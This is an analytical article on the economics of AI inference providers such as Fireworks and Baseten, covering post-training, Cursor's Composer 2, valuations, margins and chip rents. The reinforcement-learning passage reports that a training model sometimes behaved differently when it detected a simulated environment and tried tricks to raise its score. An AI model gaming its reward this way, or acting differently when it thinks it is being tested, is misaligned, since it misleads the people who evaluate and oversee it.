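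If the first call contains 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000, the 50 calls contain 1.725 million input tokens in total, more than 170 times as many as the first call. At the prices Fireworks now charges for GLM 5.3, that input would cost $2.42 without caching and about 52 cents with it. Some sessions are much larger. ZenML's *Building Cursor Composer*, a summary of a talk by Cursor, describes a modern agent run as using 100,000 to a million tokens and hundreds of tool calls.

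Activant, citing Amazon's results call, reports that Amazon's cloud business served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all the years before. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. This favors any company that already has chips, regardless of its software, so a provider's fast growth in these months is weak evidence that its technology is special.

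### Post-training as a product

Fireworks sells several kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example requests with the answers it wants, and training makes the model more likely to answer that way. A medical company might supply several thousand recorded consultations, each with a note that a doctor has approved. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. It suits customers who can tell which answer is better but would struggle to write the ideal one.

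Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score the results, not example answers. The model attempts each task several times (Dzhulgakov mentioned 16 or 128), and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass a test worth one point, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that task.

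Reinforcement learning trains a model towards whatever the scoring rule rewards, so writing that rule is much of the work. For code, the rule can be a set of automatic tests. For summaries, a second language model can grade each attempt against written criteria. Dzhulgakov warned that reinforcement learning is "really good at encouraging cheating". Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's model, said that the model sometimes behaved differently when it detected that its environment was simulated, and tried tricks to raise its score. Dzhulgakov said that customers usually need both supervised training, which adds knowledge, and reinforcement learning, which sharpens behaviour.

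The customer also chooses how much of the model to change. Training a LoRA adapter takes far fewer chips than retraining the whole model. For Kimi K2.5, Fireworks AI lists eight Nvidia B300 chips for LoRA and 64 of the older B200s for training every parameter. The LoRA training fits on eight chips only because Fireworks stores most of the unchanged base model at about a quarter of its usual size.

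By February 2026, Baseten had acquired Parsed, a reinforcement learning startup that already worked with Baseten's customers. Blackbird (2026), a venture firm that had just invested in Baseten, wrote that Parsed would build tailored models for customers and help them move to Baseten faster. Blackbird also claimed that specialised open models would cut a company's bill from OpenAI or Anthropic by 60% to 80%, but gave no supporting data.

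### What a customer can take to a rival

Blackbird expects the choice of an inference provider to be "one of the stickiest decisions of the next decade". In its announcement of the same funding round, Baseten promised customers "no lock-in" around their models. Both can be true if customers stay because the service is good, but investors usually mean more than that by "sticky".

Activant argues that tuning creates that stronger tie because a tuned model is fitted to the software of the provider that trained it and will perform differently elsewhere. Activant also wrote in August 2026 that Fireworks did not let customers export tuned models, while Baseten sold ownership and portability as part of its product. The export rule looks like the bigger obstacle to switching providers, because another provider can run the tuned model and optimise its own software for it only if the customer has the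 file.

A customer without the file can still take its training examples, tests and scoring rules, and download the same open-weight base model. It would then have to repeat the training elsewhere and check that the new version behaved as well as the old one. This may be a modest job for a small adapter. Activant estimates that a failed run of large-scale reinforcement learning could cost eight figures, but it bases that on the budgets of leading AI labs, and few buyers of post-training are likely to spend that much.

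A large partner can also take over the customer relationship. In March 2026 Microsoft added Fireworks' service to Foundry, the part of its Azure cloud where businesses build with AI models, and let customers use their own tuned weights. Activant reads the deal as a sign that Fireworks' software was hard to copy, since Microsoft could have built its own. But Microsoft kept the billing and the controls that customers use, so Activant expects any customer loyalty to go mainly to Microsoft.

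### How Cursor built Composer

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were also selling coding tools to the same customers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes how this left Cursor little freedom in setting prices. Cursor released its first agent model, Composer, on 29 October 2025. Willison noted at the time that Cursor advertised it as four times faster than similarly intelligent models.

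Composer 2 followed on 19 March 2026, priced at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cassano explained that a model can store only a limited amount in its parameters, so a smaller and cheaper model can do the job if all of that space goes to software engineering inside Cursor.

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as the base model for Composer 2, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It compared candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently they ran. Cursor then took the base model and continued training it to predict the next token, using a large dataset of mostly code. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, the versions that predicted code better after this stage also did better after reinforcement learning.

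For the reinforcement learning itself, Cursor built simulated workspaces that imitated real sessions as closely as possible. It also changed the usual GRPO method, which subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Cursor left out the division because it can give trivial differences as much weight as important ones. Suppose one of four attempts at a task passes, for scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Under standard GRPO, the successful attempt counts as +1.73. If all four pass but one has slightly tidier code, for scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1.04, the tidier attempt also counts as +1.73, so the model would learn as much from slightly tidier code as from solving the problem.

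Cursor also made the model pay for long answers, because its customers pay for tokens and wait for them. The penalty is

**((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) ÷ (*k*(1 − *q*))**

where *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns an attempt uses, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points. Between 8 and 15 units, it takes 7 more units to cost another 2. This pushes the model to finish easy jobs quickly without punishing it much for long work on hard ones. Training also taught the model to summarise its own progress when its memory filled up. Cassano said that this let a model with room for 200,000 tokens work through millions.

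### What Fireworks did

According to the Composer 2 technical report, Cursor built and ran the simulated workspaces and the trainer, which updates the model's parameters. Fireworks ran the inference for all the attempts that the model made at its tasks. This was a large job, and Sequoia's interviewer said that Dzhulgakov spent several months helping at Cursor. Activant describes a broader role for Fireworks, writing that Cursor trained Composer 2 "entirely on Fireworks training infrastructure".

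The simplest way to organise such a training run is to alternate between having the model attempt a batch of tasks and having the trainer update it, but this leaves half the chips idle at any time. Cursor and Fireworks ran both steps at once. The trainer could therefore update the model while an attempt was still under way, and the inference servers needed new parameters every few minutes to keep their version of the model close to the trainer's.

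Copying the whole model each time would have meant sending about a terabyte. But each round of reinforcement learning changes the parameters so slightly that most of them stay exactly the same once rounded to 16 bits. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* gives an example in which the full model was 1,024 gibibytes and the average update was 20.3, or 2% of that. Over 50 updates, the method cut the data sent by about 94%. The saving is less than 98% because the system also sends a full copy occasionally. Two full copies and 48 smaller updates would give the reported figure. Cursor's own updates were smaller still, at "a handful of gigabytes", according to its report.

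Because the updates were small, the inference chips didn't have to be next to the trainer. Cursor used three or sometimes four clusters around the world, which are easier to find than one huge cluster. It could also borrow chips that normally served its own customers. According to Cassano, who is quoted on Fireworks AI's website, Cursor ran more training when user traffic was low and less when it was high. Since Fireworks ran both services, the same chips could be used for training at night.

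The most awkward problem came from rounding. At every layer that uses them, Kimi K2.5 sends each token to 8 of 384 blocks of parameters, called experts. The trainer and the inference servers do the same calculations slightly differently, and a difference in the fifth decimal place can send a token to expert 9 instead of expert 7. The trainer would then adjust expert 9 based on what expert 7 had produced. So Fireworks' servers recorded which experts they had used, and the trainer normally followed that record instead of choosing again. Activant cites this need for matching numbers as a reason to buy training and inference from one supplier. Composer 2 shows that a customer with engineers as good as Cursor's can also match the numbers using its own trainer.

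Cassano said that Cursor used Fireworks because free inference software was much slower and Cursor preferred to put its own engineers on training. He estimated that an efficient run needs only a third as many chips for inference as for training, because training on a token takes roughly three times as much work as generating it. Dzhulgakov said that runs conventionally use two-thirds of their chips for inference. By those ratios, an efficient run with 300 training chips would need 100 chips for inference, while a conventional one would need 600. The figures are idealised and come from a supplier and its customer, but they explain why a company with a capable research team would still pay for the service.

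### What the tuning achieved

Cursor published these scores in its technical report. Where a second number appears in brackets, it is the model developer's own.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, its base | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

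Composer 2's big gain over Kimi K2.5 is on CursorBench, which Cursor wrote using real sessions by its own engineers. Its tasks are arguably closer to daily work than public ones, with vaguer instructions and a median of 181 changed lines, against 7 to 10 in two public tests. But Cursor trained the model to work in this setting, and nobody outside the company can check the questions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than a point above the figure Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. Whether it beat Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench depends on which of Anthropic's scores one uses. Tuning seems to have made a good general model much better in Cursor's product and somewhat better elsewhere, which would be enough for most buyers of post-training.

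### The missing name

Cursor's launch post did not mention Kimi. Within hours, a developer who goes by Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a local server and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed on 20 March that the model was built on Kimi. In a post quoted by Dataconomy, he wrote that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, with the rest going into Cursor's own training. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then admitted, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog".

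Moonshot's statement, which Willison reproduced, congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership." VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had met the attribution terms of Kimi's public licence. The episode was good publicity for Fireworks. It also showed that Cursor relied on Fireworks for its commercial licence to the base model as well as for inference. A customer in that position would probably need a new agreement with Moonshot before switching providers, even if it had all the parameters of its tuned model.

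Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the new version is built on Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the computing. Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which is part of the company that later bought Cursor.

### Four funding rounds in a year

Baseten raised $75 million in February 2025 and another $150 million that September, in a round led by the investment firm Bond. Garfinkle (2025) wrote in *Baseten, AI inference unicorn, raises $150 million at $2.15 billion valuation* that the September round almost tripled the company's valuation, which puts the earlier one somewhat above $700 million. Srivastava told Garfinkle that revenue had grown more than tenfold in 12 months, without giving an amount. The last known figure, in the mid single-digit millions, was for 2023, so it is too old to use with that growth rate to estimate revenue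 in 2025.

Garfinkle asked Jill Chase of CapitalG, one of the new investors, what would happen if the AI boom ended. Chase replied that all AI use depends on inference and would keep growing even if only three companies were left to sell AI products. The argument is fair for inference as a whole but weaker for Baseten, because three very large companies could easily run their own models.

On 28 October 2025 Fireworks announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $4 billion, about seven times its valuation of July 2024. Orrick's *Fireworks AI Raises $250 Million Series C at $4 Billion Valuation* (2025) confirms that the valuation is post-money and names Lightspeed, Index Ventures and Evantic as the lead investors. According to SiliconANGLE's *Fireworks AI raises $250M at $4B valuation* (2025), Qiao told the Wall Street Journal that annual recurring revenue had reached $280 million,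 with about 115 employees. The valuation was therefore about 14 times that revenue. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, estimated that roughly 80% of large companies were not yet advanced enough to do the engineering that Fireworks supports.

In January 2026 Baseten raised $300 million at a $5 billion valuation, more than double its valuation in September. It did not disclose its revenue in the announcement. Based on Sacra's revenue figure of $600 million for March, the valuation would be about eight times revenue, but revenue was probably lower in January, which would make the true multiple higher. Baseten had now raised a total of $585 million, compared with $327 million for Fireworks. Fireworks had reached a similar valuation three months earlier, and its known revenue was enough to justify it.

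Nvidia was an anchor investor in Baseten's January round, alongside IVP and CapitalG. It had backed Fireworks in 2024 and again in October 2025, together with its rival AMD. Nvidia therefore owned shares in two competitors that ran their services largely on its chips. Qiao said that Fireworks would spend part of its new money on more GPUs, so some of Nvidia's investment was likely to return to it as sales. The stakes may also have been a hedge against Amazon and Google, which design their own inference chips. Customers that chose Baseten or Fireworks over those companies' clouds were more likely to use Nvidia's chips.

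## May 2026: what was reported and what the figures implied

On 26 May 2026, The Information reported that Baseten had recently held talks to raise $1 billion at a valuation of $11 billion, including the new money. It cited one person with knowledge of the fundraising. That evening in the United States (27 May UTC), Bloomberg reported that Fireworks was in talks for a round at a $15 billion valuation, citing people familiar with the matter. One of them said that Index Ventures, already an investor, would co-lead the round. Bloomberg added that the round was incomplete and the details could change. Fireworks and Index declined to comment.

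Three days later, Renbarger and Weber combined the two stories in Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital. Their headline gave the startups "Decacorn Status", though in the text they wrote only that the two were "reportedly entering the decacorn club." AINews also left "reportedly" out of its headline, *New AI Infra decacorns*. Neither company was yet a decacorn, a startup valued at $10 billion or more. In their last completed rounds, investors had valued Fireworks at $4 billion and Baseten at $5 billion, or $9 billion together. The talks implied a combined valuation of $26 billion, but no one had announced a sale of shares at the new prices.

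Earlier reports of this kind about inference companies had held up fairly well. Before Fireworks announced its October 2025 round, Muppidi's *AI Cloud Startup Fireworks Discusses $4 Billion Valuation Deal With Lightspeed, Index* cited two people on the price and the lead investors, and both details proved right. Ben's Bites' *Together AI is in talks to raise ~$1B* relays a report, also from The Information, that Together AI was discussing a valuation of $7.5 billion before the new money. According to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), Together AI raised $800 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion including the new money, which matches the reported $7.5 billion, though the investment was slightly smaller than the roughly $1 billion under discussion.

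Two cases don't prove much, especially since talks that collapse often leave no announcement to check the reports against. People who leak the terms of a funding round may also have a stake in it, because a company or an early investor gains if other investors hear that the price is rising.

### The revenue claims

Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, posted on X on 27 May, the day after Bloomberg's story, that the company had passed $800 million in annualised revenue. Renbarger and Weber give the starting point as $250 million in late October 2025. That is less than the $280 million Qiao gave at the time, according to SiliconANGLE, but it may be a month older.

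Most of the growth seems to have come in 2026. Sacra's profile of Fireworks AI estimates that annualised revenue was about $305 million at the end of 2025. If that estimate and the $280 million figure are both right, revenue grew by about 4% a month in the last two months of 2025 and by about 21% a month from then until May.

Fireworks' growth also circulated in a shorter form, "4x revenue growth, apart from Cursor, in Q1". This could mean that revenue from all customers except Cursor quadrupled during the first quarter of 2026. It could also mean that this revenue was four times as high as in the first quarter of 2025, which would be much slower growth. "Apart from" could even mean "in addition to", with Cursor's own growth coming on top of the 4x.

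The first reading would imply that Cursor was a very large customer. If the whole company had about $800 million of annualised revenue in May, revenue from customers other than Cursor can't have been much higher than that in March. Under this reading, that revenue had quadrupled since the start of the year, so it began at $200 million or less. Sacra estimated total revenue at the start of the year at $305 million, which would leave at least $105 million, or about a third, from Cursor. If Cursor's spending stayed level during the quarter, its share at the start would have been at least 46%. The other two readings imply nothing about Cursor's share.

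For Baseten, Renbarger and Weber reported a jump to $600 million from $200 million "at the start of the quarter". The jump came in the first quarter, although in an article from late May the phrase would normally refer to the quarter that began in April. PYMNTS's *Inference Firm Baseten Eyes Funding Round at $11 Billion Valuation*, citing The Information's source, gives $200 million at the beginning of the first quarter and around $600 million at its end. Sacra also dates the two figures to December 2025 and March 2026. Divided by twelve, they put Baseten's monthly sales at about $17 million in December and about $50 million in March.

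The source told The Information that the $600 million was 20 times the annualised revenue of March 2025, which makes the earlier figure about $30 million. Sacra's figure of 1,900% growth is the same twentyfold rise and may come from the same report, so it is weak confirmation. In *Announcing our Series F*, from June, Baseten also claims that revenue grew 20 times in a year, which supports the growth rate, but it doesn't give an amount. In May, one unnamed person was the only source for both the $11 billion and the $600 million.

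### Most of the rise in price came from revenue

Baseten's $11 billion valuation would have been about 18 times its annualised revenue, and Fireworks' $15 billion valuation about 19 times. In October 2025, Fireworks was valued at 16 times its revenue using the $250 million figure, or 14 times using the $280 million figure.

Fireworks' valuation would therefore have risen by a factor of 3.75 in seven months, while its revenue rose by a factor of about three. If investors had kept the multiple of 16, revenue of $800 million would have supported a valuation of $12.8 billion. On that basis, revenue growth explains $8.8 billion of the $11 billion increase, and a higher multiple explains the other $2.2 billion. If the starting revenue was $280 million instead, revenue growth explains $7.4 billion and the higher multiple explains $3.6 billion.

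Even this probably overstates how much more generous investors became. The $4 billion price was already under discussion before the October announcement, and Fireworks presumably had less revenue then, so the investors who agreed to the price may have had in mind a multiple well above 16 times revenue.

Baseten's valuation fell as a multiple of revenue between January and May 2026. In January, investors valued the company at $5 billion, or 25 times its annualised revenue of about $200 million at the end of December. Revenue then tripled, but the valuation under discussion in May was only 2.2 times as high. At January's multiple, Baseten would have been worth $15 billion, and PYMNTS reports that some investors made offers at around that valuation.

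If Baseten had offers at a $15 billion valuation while it was discussing $11 billion, it may have settled on a price with its preferred investors before the higher offers came in. In June it sold shares at valuations of both $11 billion and $13 billion.

### The choice of month

The multiple of 18 is calculated as if March were a typical month for Baseten, but it was the company's best so far. Because revenue tripled in a quarter, the choice of month matters more than most arguments about what multiple is fair. The table shows what an $11 billion valuation would mean if Baseten had grown at a steady 44% a month from December to March. The December and March figures are reported, and the rest are calculated from that assumption.

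| Revenue used | Annualised revenue | Multiple at $11 billion |
|---|---|---|
| December × 12 | $200 million | 55 |
| January × 12 | $288 million | 38 |
| February × 12 | $416 million | 26 |
| March × 12 | $600 million | 18 |
| First quarter × 4 | $435 million | 25 |

Growth may not have been that smooth. Renbarger and Weber mention "a strong month for growth". In the extreme case, where revenue stayed flat through February and all the growth came in March, the quarter's sales would have been about $83 million, or $333 million annualized, which gives a multiple of 33.

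If revenue also grew steadily between March and December 2025, Baseten took in roughly $180 million in the 12 months to March 2026, and the price was about 60 times that amount. The price was only 18 times March's annualized revenue, so it depended heavily on revenue staying at March's level.

The choice of month also affects the comparison between the two companies. Fireworks' $800 million was current in late May, while Baseten's $600 million was two months old. If Baseten's revenue had grown by 10% a month in April and May, it would have reached $726 million, and the company's multiple would have been 15 instead of 18. Investors may well have been offering noticeably less for each dollar of Baseten's revenue than for each dollar of Fireworks'.

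*The Inference Market Map*, Maheshwari's overview for investors with figures up to late May, listed Fireworks at $315 million of annualised revenue alongside the talks at a $15 billion valuation. That revenue figure was old, and dividing the valuation by it gives a misleading multiple of about 48, which makes the price look far out of line with Baseten's.

### Seven cents per million tokens

Fireworks also publishes the number of tokens it processes, so it is possible to estimate how much it earns per token:

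**revenue per million tokens = annualised revenue ÷ (365 × millions of tokens per day)**

In June 2026, a draft of Fireworks AI's home page gave its volume as more than 30 trillion tokens a day. With revenue of $800 million a year, that comes to about 7.3 cents per million tokens. The result is approximate because both figures are minimums and come from slightly different dates.

Whether this was more or less than in October 2025 depends on which of the company's figures one uses. In its funding announcement that month, Fireworks AI said it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day. In July 2026, it said volume had grown from 15 trillion to more than 40 trillion since the previous round. Both statements can be true, since 15 trillion is more than 10 trillion, but they give different results. At 10 trillion tokens a day, Fireworks earned between 6.8 and 7.7 cents per million tokens in October,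 depending on whether revenue was $250 million or $280 million. At 15 trillion, it earned between 4.6 and 5.1 cents.

The July announcement further complicates the comparison because it describes revenue as "up 5x year-over-year from its last funding round", although that round was only nine months old. A fivefold rise to $1 billion implies a starting point of $200 million, below both of the October figures. The company may have been comparing with the summer of 2025. If the 15 trillion tokens a day also date from then, revenue per million tokens was 3.7 cents at that time and had doubled by May.

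If the October announcement is the better guide, revenue per token hardly changed, and Fireworks grew by serving about three times as many tokens. If the July announcement is the better guide, customers were also paying more per token, perhaps because they had moved to larger models or were buying more training. A price rise is unlikely to be the main reason, because *Inference Platform Economics* reports that Fireworks' $1 increase in hourly chip rental took effect only on 1 May.

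The average of seven cents per million tokens is far below Fireworks' list prices. The example request in its documentation is mostly cached input, and at the prices for GLM 5.3 it costs 55 cents per million tokens overall. Caching can't explain the whole gap, because even a request of only cached input would cost 26 cents per million, more than three times the average. The half-price rate for jobs that can wait would reduce the example to about 27 cents, still nearly four times the average.

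Some of the difference must come from smaller models, which are often enough once customers have tuned them for one narrow task. Fireworks' prices are also negotiable at high volume, according to *Inference Platform Economics*, and a few very large buyers could lower the average considerably.

Dedicated machines are probably another large part of the explanation, because their customers pay by the hour rather than by the token. At $8 an hour for an H100, an effective price of 7.3 cents per million tokens implies about 110 million tokens an hour, or 30,000 a second. With the same mix as the example request, the chip would write about 1,000 of those tokens each second. The rest would be input, with about 4,000 tokens read fresh and 25,000 reused from the cache. A busy chip running a modest model could plausibly do that.

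The true average for inference is lower than 7.3 cents, since the $800 million presumably includes income from training models as well as running them. Fireworks' average is also not comparable with the prices Maheshwari gives for the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are around 400 times as high at $25 to $30 per million output tokens. Those are list prices for output alone, while most of the tokens in Fireworks' average are probably input.

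### The other inference companies

The valuation of Modal, another inference company, was also rising. On 21 May, Modal (2026) announced that it had raised $355 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, about 15 times its annualised revenue of more than $300 million. Unlike the Baseten and Fireworks talks, this was a completed deal, and the company had announced it itself.

But not all of Modal's new investors paid the headline price. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company raised the money in two tranches and that the first group of investors bought in at a valuation of $2.5 billion, or about eight times revenue. Revenue had risen from $60 million in September, and demand was strong enough that Modal had trouble finding chips. It was renting from 13 infrastructure companies, up from five.

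Modal is also only partly an inference company. More than a third of its revenue comes from "sandboxes", isolated environments where AI agents can run code without endangering anything else. Its investors were therefore paying for a different mix of products from Baseten's or Fireworks's.

Fal, which runs models that generate images, video and audio, had the highest multiple of the group. Some accounts in late May listed the companies together, but the report on Fal's fundraising was older than the others. TBPN Digest's *Fal.ai in advanced talks to raise $300–350M at $8B valuation* (2026), dated 19 March, reported annualised revenue of $400 million, double the October figure.

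It is less clear whether Together AI had already raised new money by May. PYMNTS, summarising The Information, wrote that the company had recently done so at a $7.5 billion valuation, while Renbarger and Weber still described it as reportedly in talks. Its annualised revenue had reached about $1 billion, more than any of the others.

| Company | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple | Status in late May |
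|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fal | $8 billion | $400 million (March) | 20 | in talks, reported in March |
| Fireworks | $15 billion | $800 million (May) | 19 | in talks |
| Baseten | $11 billion | $600 million (March) | 18 | in talks |
| Modal | $4.65 billion | $300 million (May) | 15 | announced |
| Together AI | $7.5 billion before new money | $1 billion (February) | 7.5 | accounts differ |

Adding the $1 billion that Together AI was seeking would raise its multiple to 8.5, less than half that of Fireworks or Baseten. DeepInfra, the discounter from the 2023 price war, was much smaller. According to Maheshwari, it raised $107 million in May and processed nearly five trillion tokens a week, an amount Fireworks processed in about four hours.

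Deedy Das, a partner at the venture firm Menlo Ventures, told Renbarger and Weber that the companies' revenue momentum was "hard to deny". Das was not a neutral observer, since Menlo had just invested in Modal and later joined Fireworks' round. But the revenue figures support his comment, at least for the first months of 2026.

Together AI was valued at a much lower multiple of revenue than the rest, and the kind of revenue it earns is a likelier reason than slow growth. Sacra's *Together AI* estimates that the company's annualised revenue rose from about $618 million at the end of 2025 to $1 billion in February. That is about 27% a month, faster than Fireworks grew between December and May. But Together AI rents out clusters of Nvidia chips as well as selling tokens, and Sacra describes its token business as high in volume and low in margin. Investors were apparently willing to pay more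 than twice as much for a dollar of revenue at Baseten or Fireworks, which makes sense only if those two could keep more of each dollar or keep their customers for longer.

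## The dispute over margins, rented chips and large customers

In May 2026, some investors doubted that Baseten and Fireworks could keep enough of each dollar of revenue to justify their valuations. One unnamed investor told Renbarger and Weber that venture firms seemed to be multiplying revenue and "assuming the margin doesn't matter". The headline of their article described margin concerns as fading as revenue soared, but the text listed several reasons to keep worrying. Both companies lease the chips they run for customers, AI labs want the same chips, and rivals sell similar products. Fireworks had also depended on Cursor as a major customer.

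### The age of the 50% figure

The only published gross margin for either company is Fireworks' 50%, which it aims to raise to 60%. Sacra's profile of Fireworks AI gives both figures without a date, next to revenue from May 2026, so they look current, but Contrary Research's profile dates them to July 2025. Around that time, The Information reported that Fireworks was in talks to raise money at a $4 billion valuation. Sacra says Fireworks gave the 60% target to investors, so both figures may well come from that fundraising.

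The 50% margin therefore predates most of Fireworks' growth and the 2026 rise in chip rents. It could have risen or fallen since. Investors in the 2026 round presumably saw newer figures in private.

Baseten appears never to have disclosed a gross margin, but its chief executive, Tuhin Srivastava, has given some indirect evidence. In No Priors' *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on the AI Inference Crunch* (2026), a podcast interview from 1 May, he said that utilisation of Baseten's chips was in the mid-90s per cent most of the time, which he called uncomfortably high. He also said that about 95% of Baseten's tokens came from dedicated deployments. Customers pay for these even when the chips are idle.

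Srivastava probably meant the share of chips assigned to a customer, not the share of the chips' computing capacity in use. The share assigned is the better measure for judging the margin. But a chip that customers pay for all day can still lose money if the rent is too high or the price too low.

### How a margin falls

The cost formula from the price war of 2023 also gives the margin on tokens:

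**gross margin = 1 − cost per million tokens ÷ price per million tokens**

Suppose a provider rents a chip for $3 an hour, uses it to produce 5,000 tokens per second and charges 40 cents per million tokens. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from either company. The chip can make 18 million tokens an hour, worth $7.20. If the provider sells 80% of them, it takes in $5.76, pays $3 for the chip and keeps $2.76, a margin of 48%. The table changes one or two inputs at a time.

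| Case | Sales per hour | Chip rent | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sold at $0.40 | $5.76 | $3 | 48% |
| 60% sold at $0.40 | $4.32 | $3 | 31% |
| 80% sold at $0.30 | $4.32 | $3 | 31% |
| 80% sold at $0.40, higher rent | $5.76 | $4 | 31% |
| 60% sold at $0.30 | $3.24 | $3 | 7% |
| 100% sold at $0.40 | $7.20 | $3 | 58% |

A drop in utilisation from 80% to 60%, a 25% price cut and a one-third rise in chip rent would each reduce gross margin by the same amount. Any two of them together would remove most of the profit. At the May price of about 19 times revenue, investors in Fireworks would be paying 39 times gross profit if its gross margin were 48%, and 61 times if it were 31%. The revenue multiple would be the same in both cases, which was the unnamed investor's complaint.

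Better utilisation alone can't raise this imaginary provider's margin to Fireworks' 60% target, because even a fully sold chip earns a margin of only 58%. The provider would also need faster software, cheaper chips or higher prices. Sacra's profile of Fireworks AI predicts that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips will help, as will a shift towards dedicated deployments, fine-tuning and contracts with large companies.

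The best reply to the unnamed investor is that gross profit grows with sales even if the margin doesn't improve. At a steady 50% margin, Fireworks' annualised gross profit would have risen from $125 million in late October 2025 to $400 million in May 2026, based on the revenue figures Renbarger and Weber give. That would be a good result for a young company, but the calculation assumes that prices and rents moved together.

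According to a16z's *Charts of the Week*, the average market price of paid tokens fell from about 90 cents per million to about 50 cents during the first part of 2026, while the number of tokens nearly doubled. The venture firm took this as proof that cheaper AI leads to more use. By the same figures, sellers' total revenue rose by only about 11%. If chip rents had stayed level, a provider would have needed 1.8 times as many tokens from each chip to keep its margin.

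Some of that drop may reflect customers moving to smaller models, which also cost less to run. Fireworks doesn't seem to have had the same decline. By its own figures, its revenue per token held steady or rose between October and May.

### Chip rents in 2026

Rents were rising for companies that lease chips. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) reports a talk that Srivastava gave in June at an event held by Altimeter, which co-led Baseten's round that month. He said cloud suppliers had told Baseten in May that its rent for Nvidia's B200 chips would rise 94%, from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour, when its contract came up for renewal in October.

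If chip rent were a company's only direct cost and its margin were 50%, an increase of that size would cut the margin to 3% unless the company raised its prices. How much of the increase a company can absorb depends on what each customer pays. Fireworks lists the B200 at $13 an hour. A provider that charged this price for 80% of the hours it leased would have a margin of 75% at Baseten's old rent and 51% at the new one. Margins on large customers are lower because they negotiate discounts.

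Both companies could also raise prices, since their rivals faced the same shortage. Fireworks added $1 to its hourly chip prices on 1 May, which would cover about 40% of the $2.47 increase that Baseten described. But the $5.10 price was only a quote, and Baseten still had four months to bargain or find another supplier.

Rents for older chips rose too, although a chip ordinarily gets cheaper once faster ones arrive. Data that a16z cites from Silicon Data, which tracks chip prices, show increases during the year for the H100 and the even older A100. In mid-October, an index of actual deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $3 chip in the example above falls between the two. The $2.74 is about 40% more than the $1.95 that Patel and Nishball assumed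 for the same chip in December 2023.

Srivastava told the Altimeter audience that a company buying its own chips waited 12 to 15 months for an order of 1,000. Renbarger and Weber blame part of the shortage on OpenAI and Anthropic, which were taking more capacity for their own work. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, 65 times the amount Baseten was then seeking, so a cloud with chips to lease could get a far larger commitment from Anthropic than from Baseten.

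The shortage also helps the startups. Customers who want to run models without them must first find chips, and a provider with leases at the old, lower rent can charge as much as competitors who pay the new, higher rent.

### Long leases and many clouds

That advantage lasts only as long as the old leases. Srivastava told No Priors that a good cloud would now require a lease of at least three to five years for about a thousand B200s, and would probably want 20% to 30% of the total upfront. At $5.10 an hour, 1,024 chips cost about $46 million a year, or $137 million over three years, with $27 million to $41 million of that due upfront. He said he had learned a lot about debt because of these capital needs, which would lead a company like his to go public sooner.

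Baseten's and Fireworks' customers commit for much shorter periods. Those on serverless inference make no commitment, and a typical reservation lasts a year. When a customer moves its work to a cheaper model or in-house, the provider's revenue falls at once, but it must keep paying for the capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026).

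Falling rents could hurt a provider with long leases more than rising rents would. Suppose Baseten signed three-year leases at $5.10 per chip per hour and market rents then fell back to $2.63. A rival with new leases could cut its prices until each chip earned $5.26 an hour and still keep a 50% margin. At the same prices, Baseten's margin would be 3%. Equipment shortages do end, so a company that signs long leases near the peak of one is betting that the shortage will outlast the leases.

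Leasing still carries less of this risk than owning, because the owner is left with the chip when the lease expires. Opinions differ widely on what an old chip will be worth. Nexithon cites a conservative estimate that a used H100 will fetch 11% to 19% of its original price by 2027. Srivastava noted that H100 rents were still rising after more than four years and speculated that the chip might have a useful life of nine years.

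Baseten has responded to the shortage by renting chips almost anywhere it can. It counted 18 clouds in May and June and now advertises more than 20 on its website. Srivastava said his engineers could get Baseten's software running at a new supplier in another country in half a day. Baseten can then send customers' requests to any cloud with spare capacity, including when another cloud fails. Bessemer Venture Partners (2026), which invested in Fireworks that summer, makes the same case for Fireworks in *Fireworks: the inference layer for the open model era*, and counts more than a dozen cloud providers in over 20 regions.

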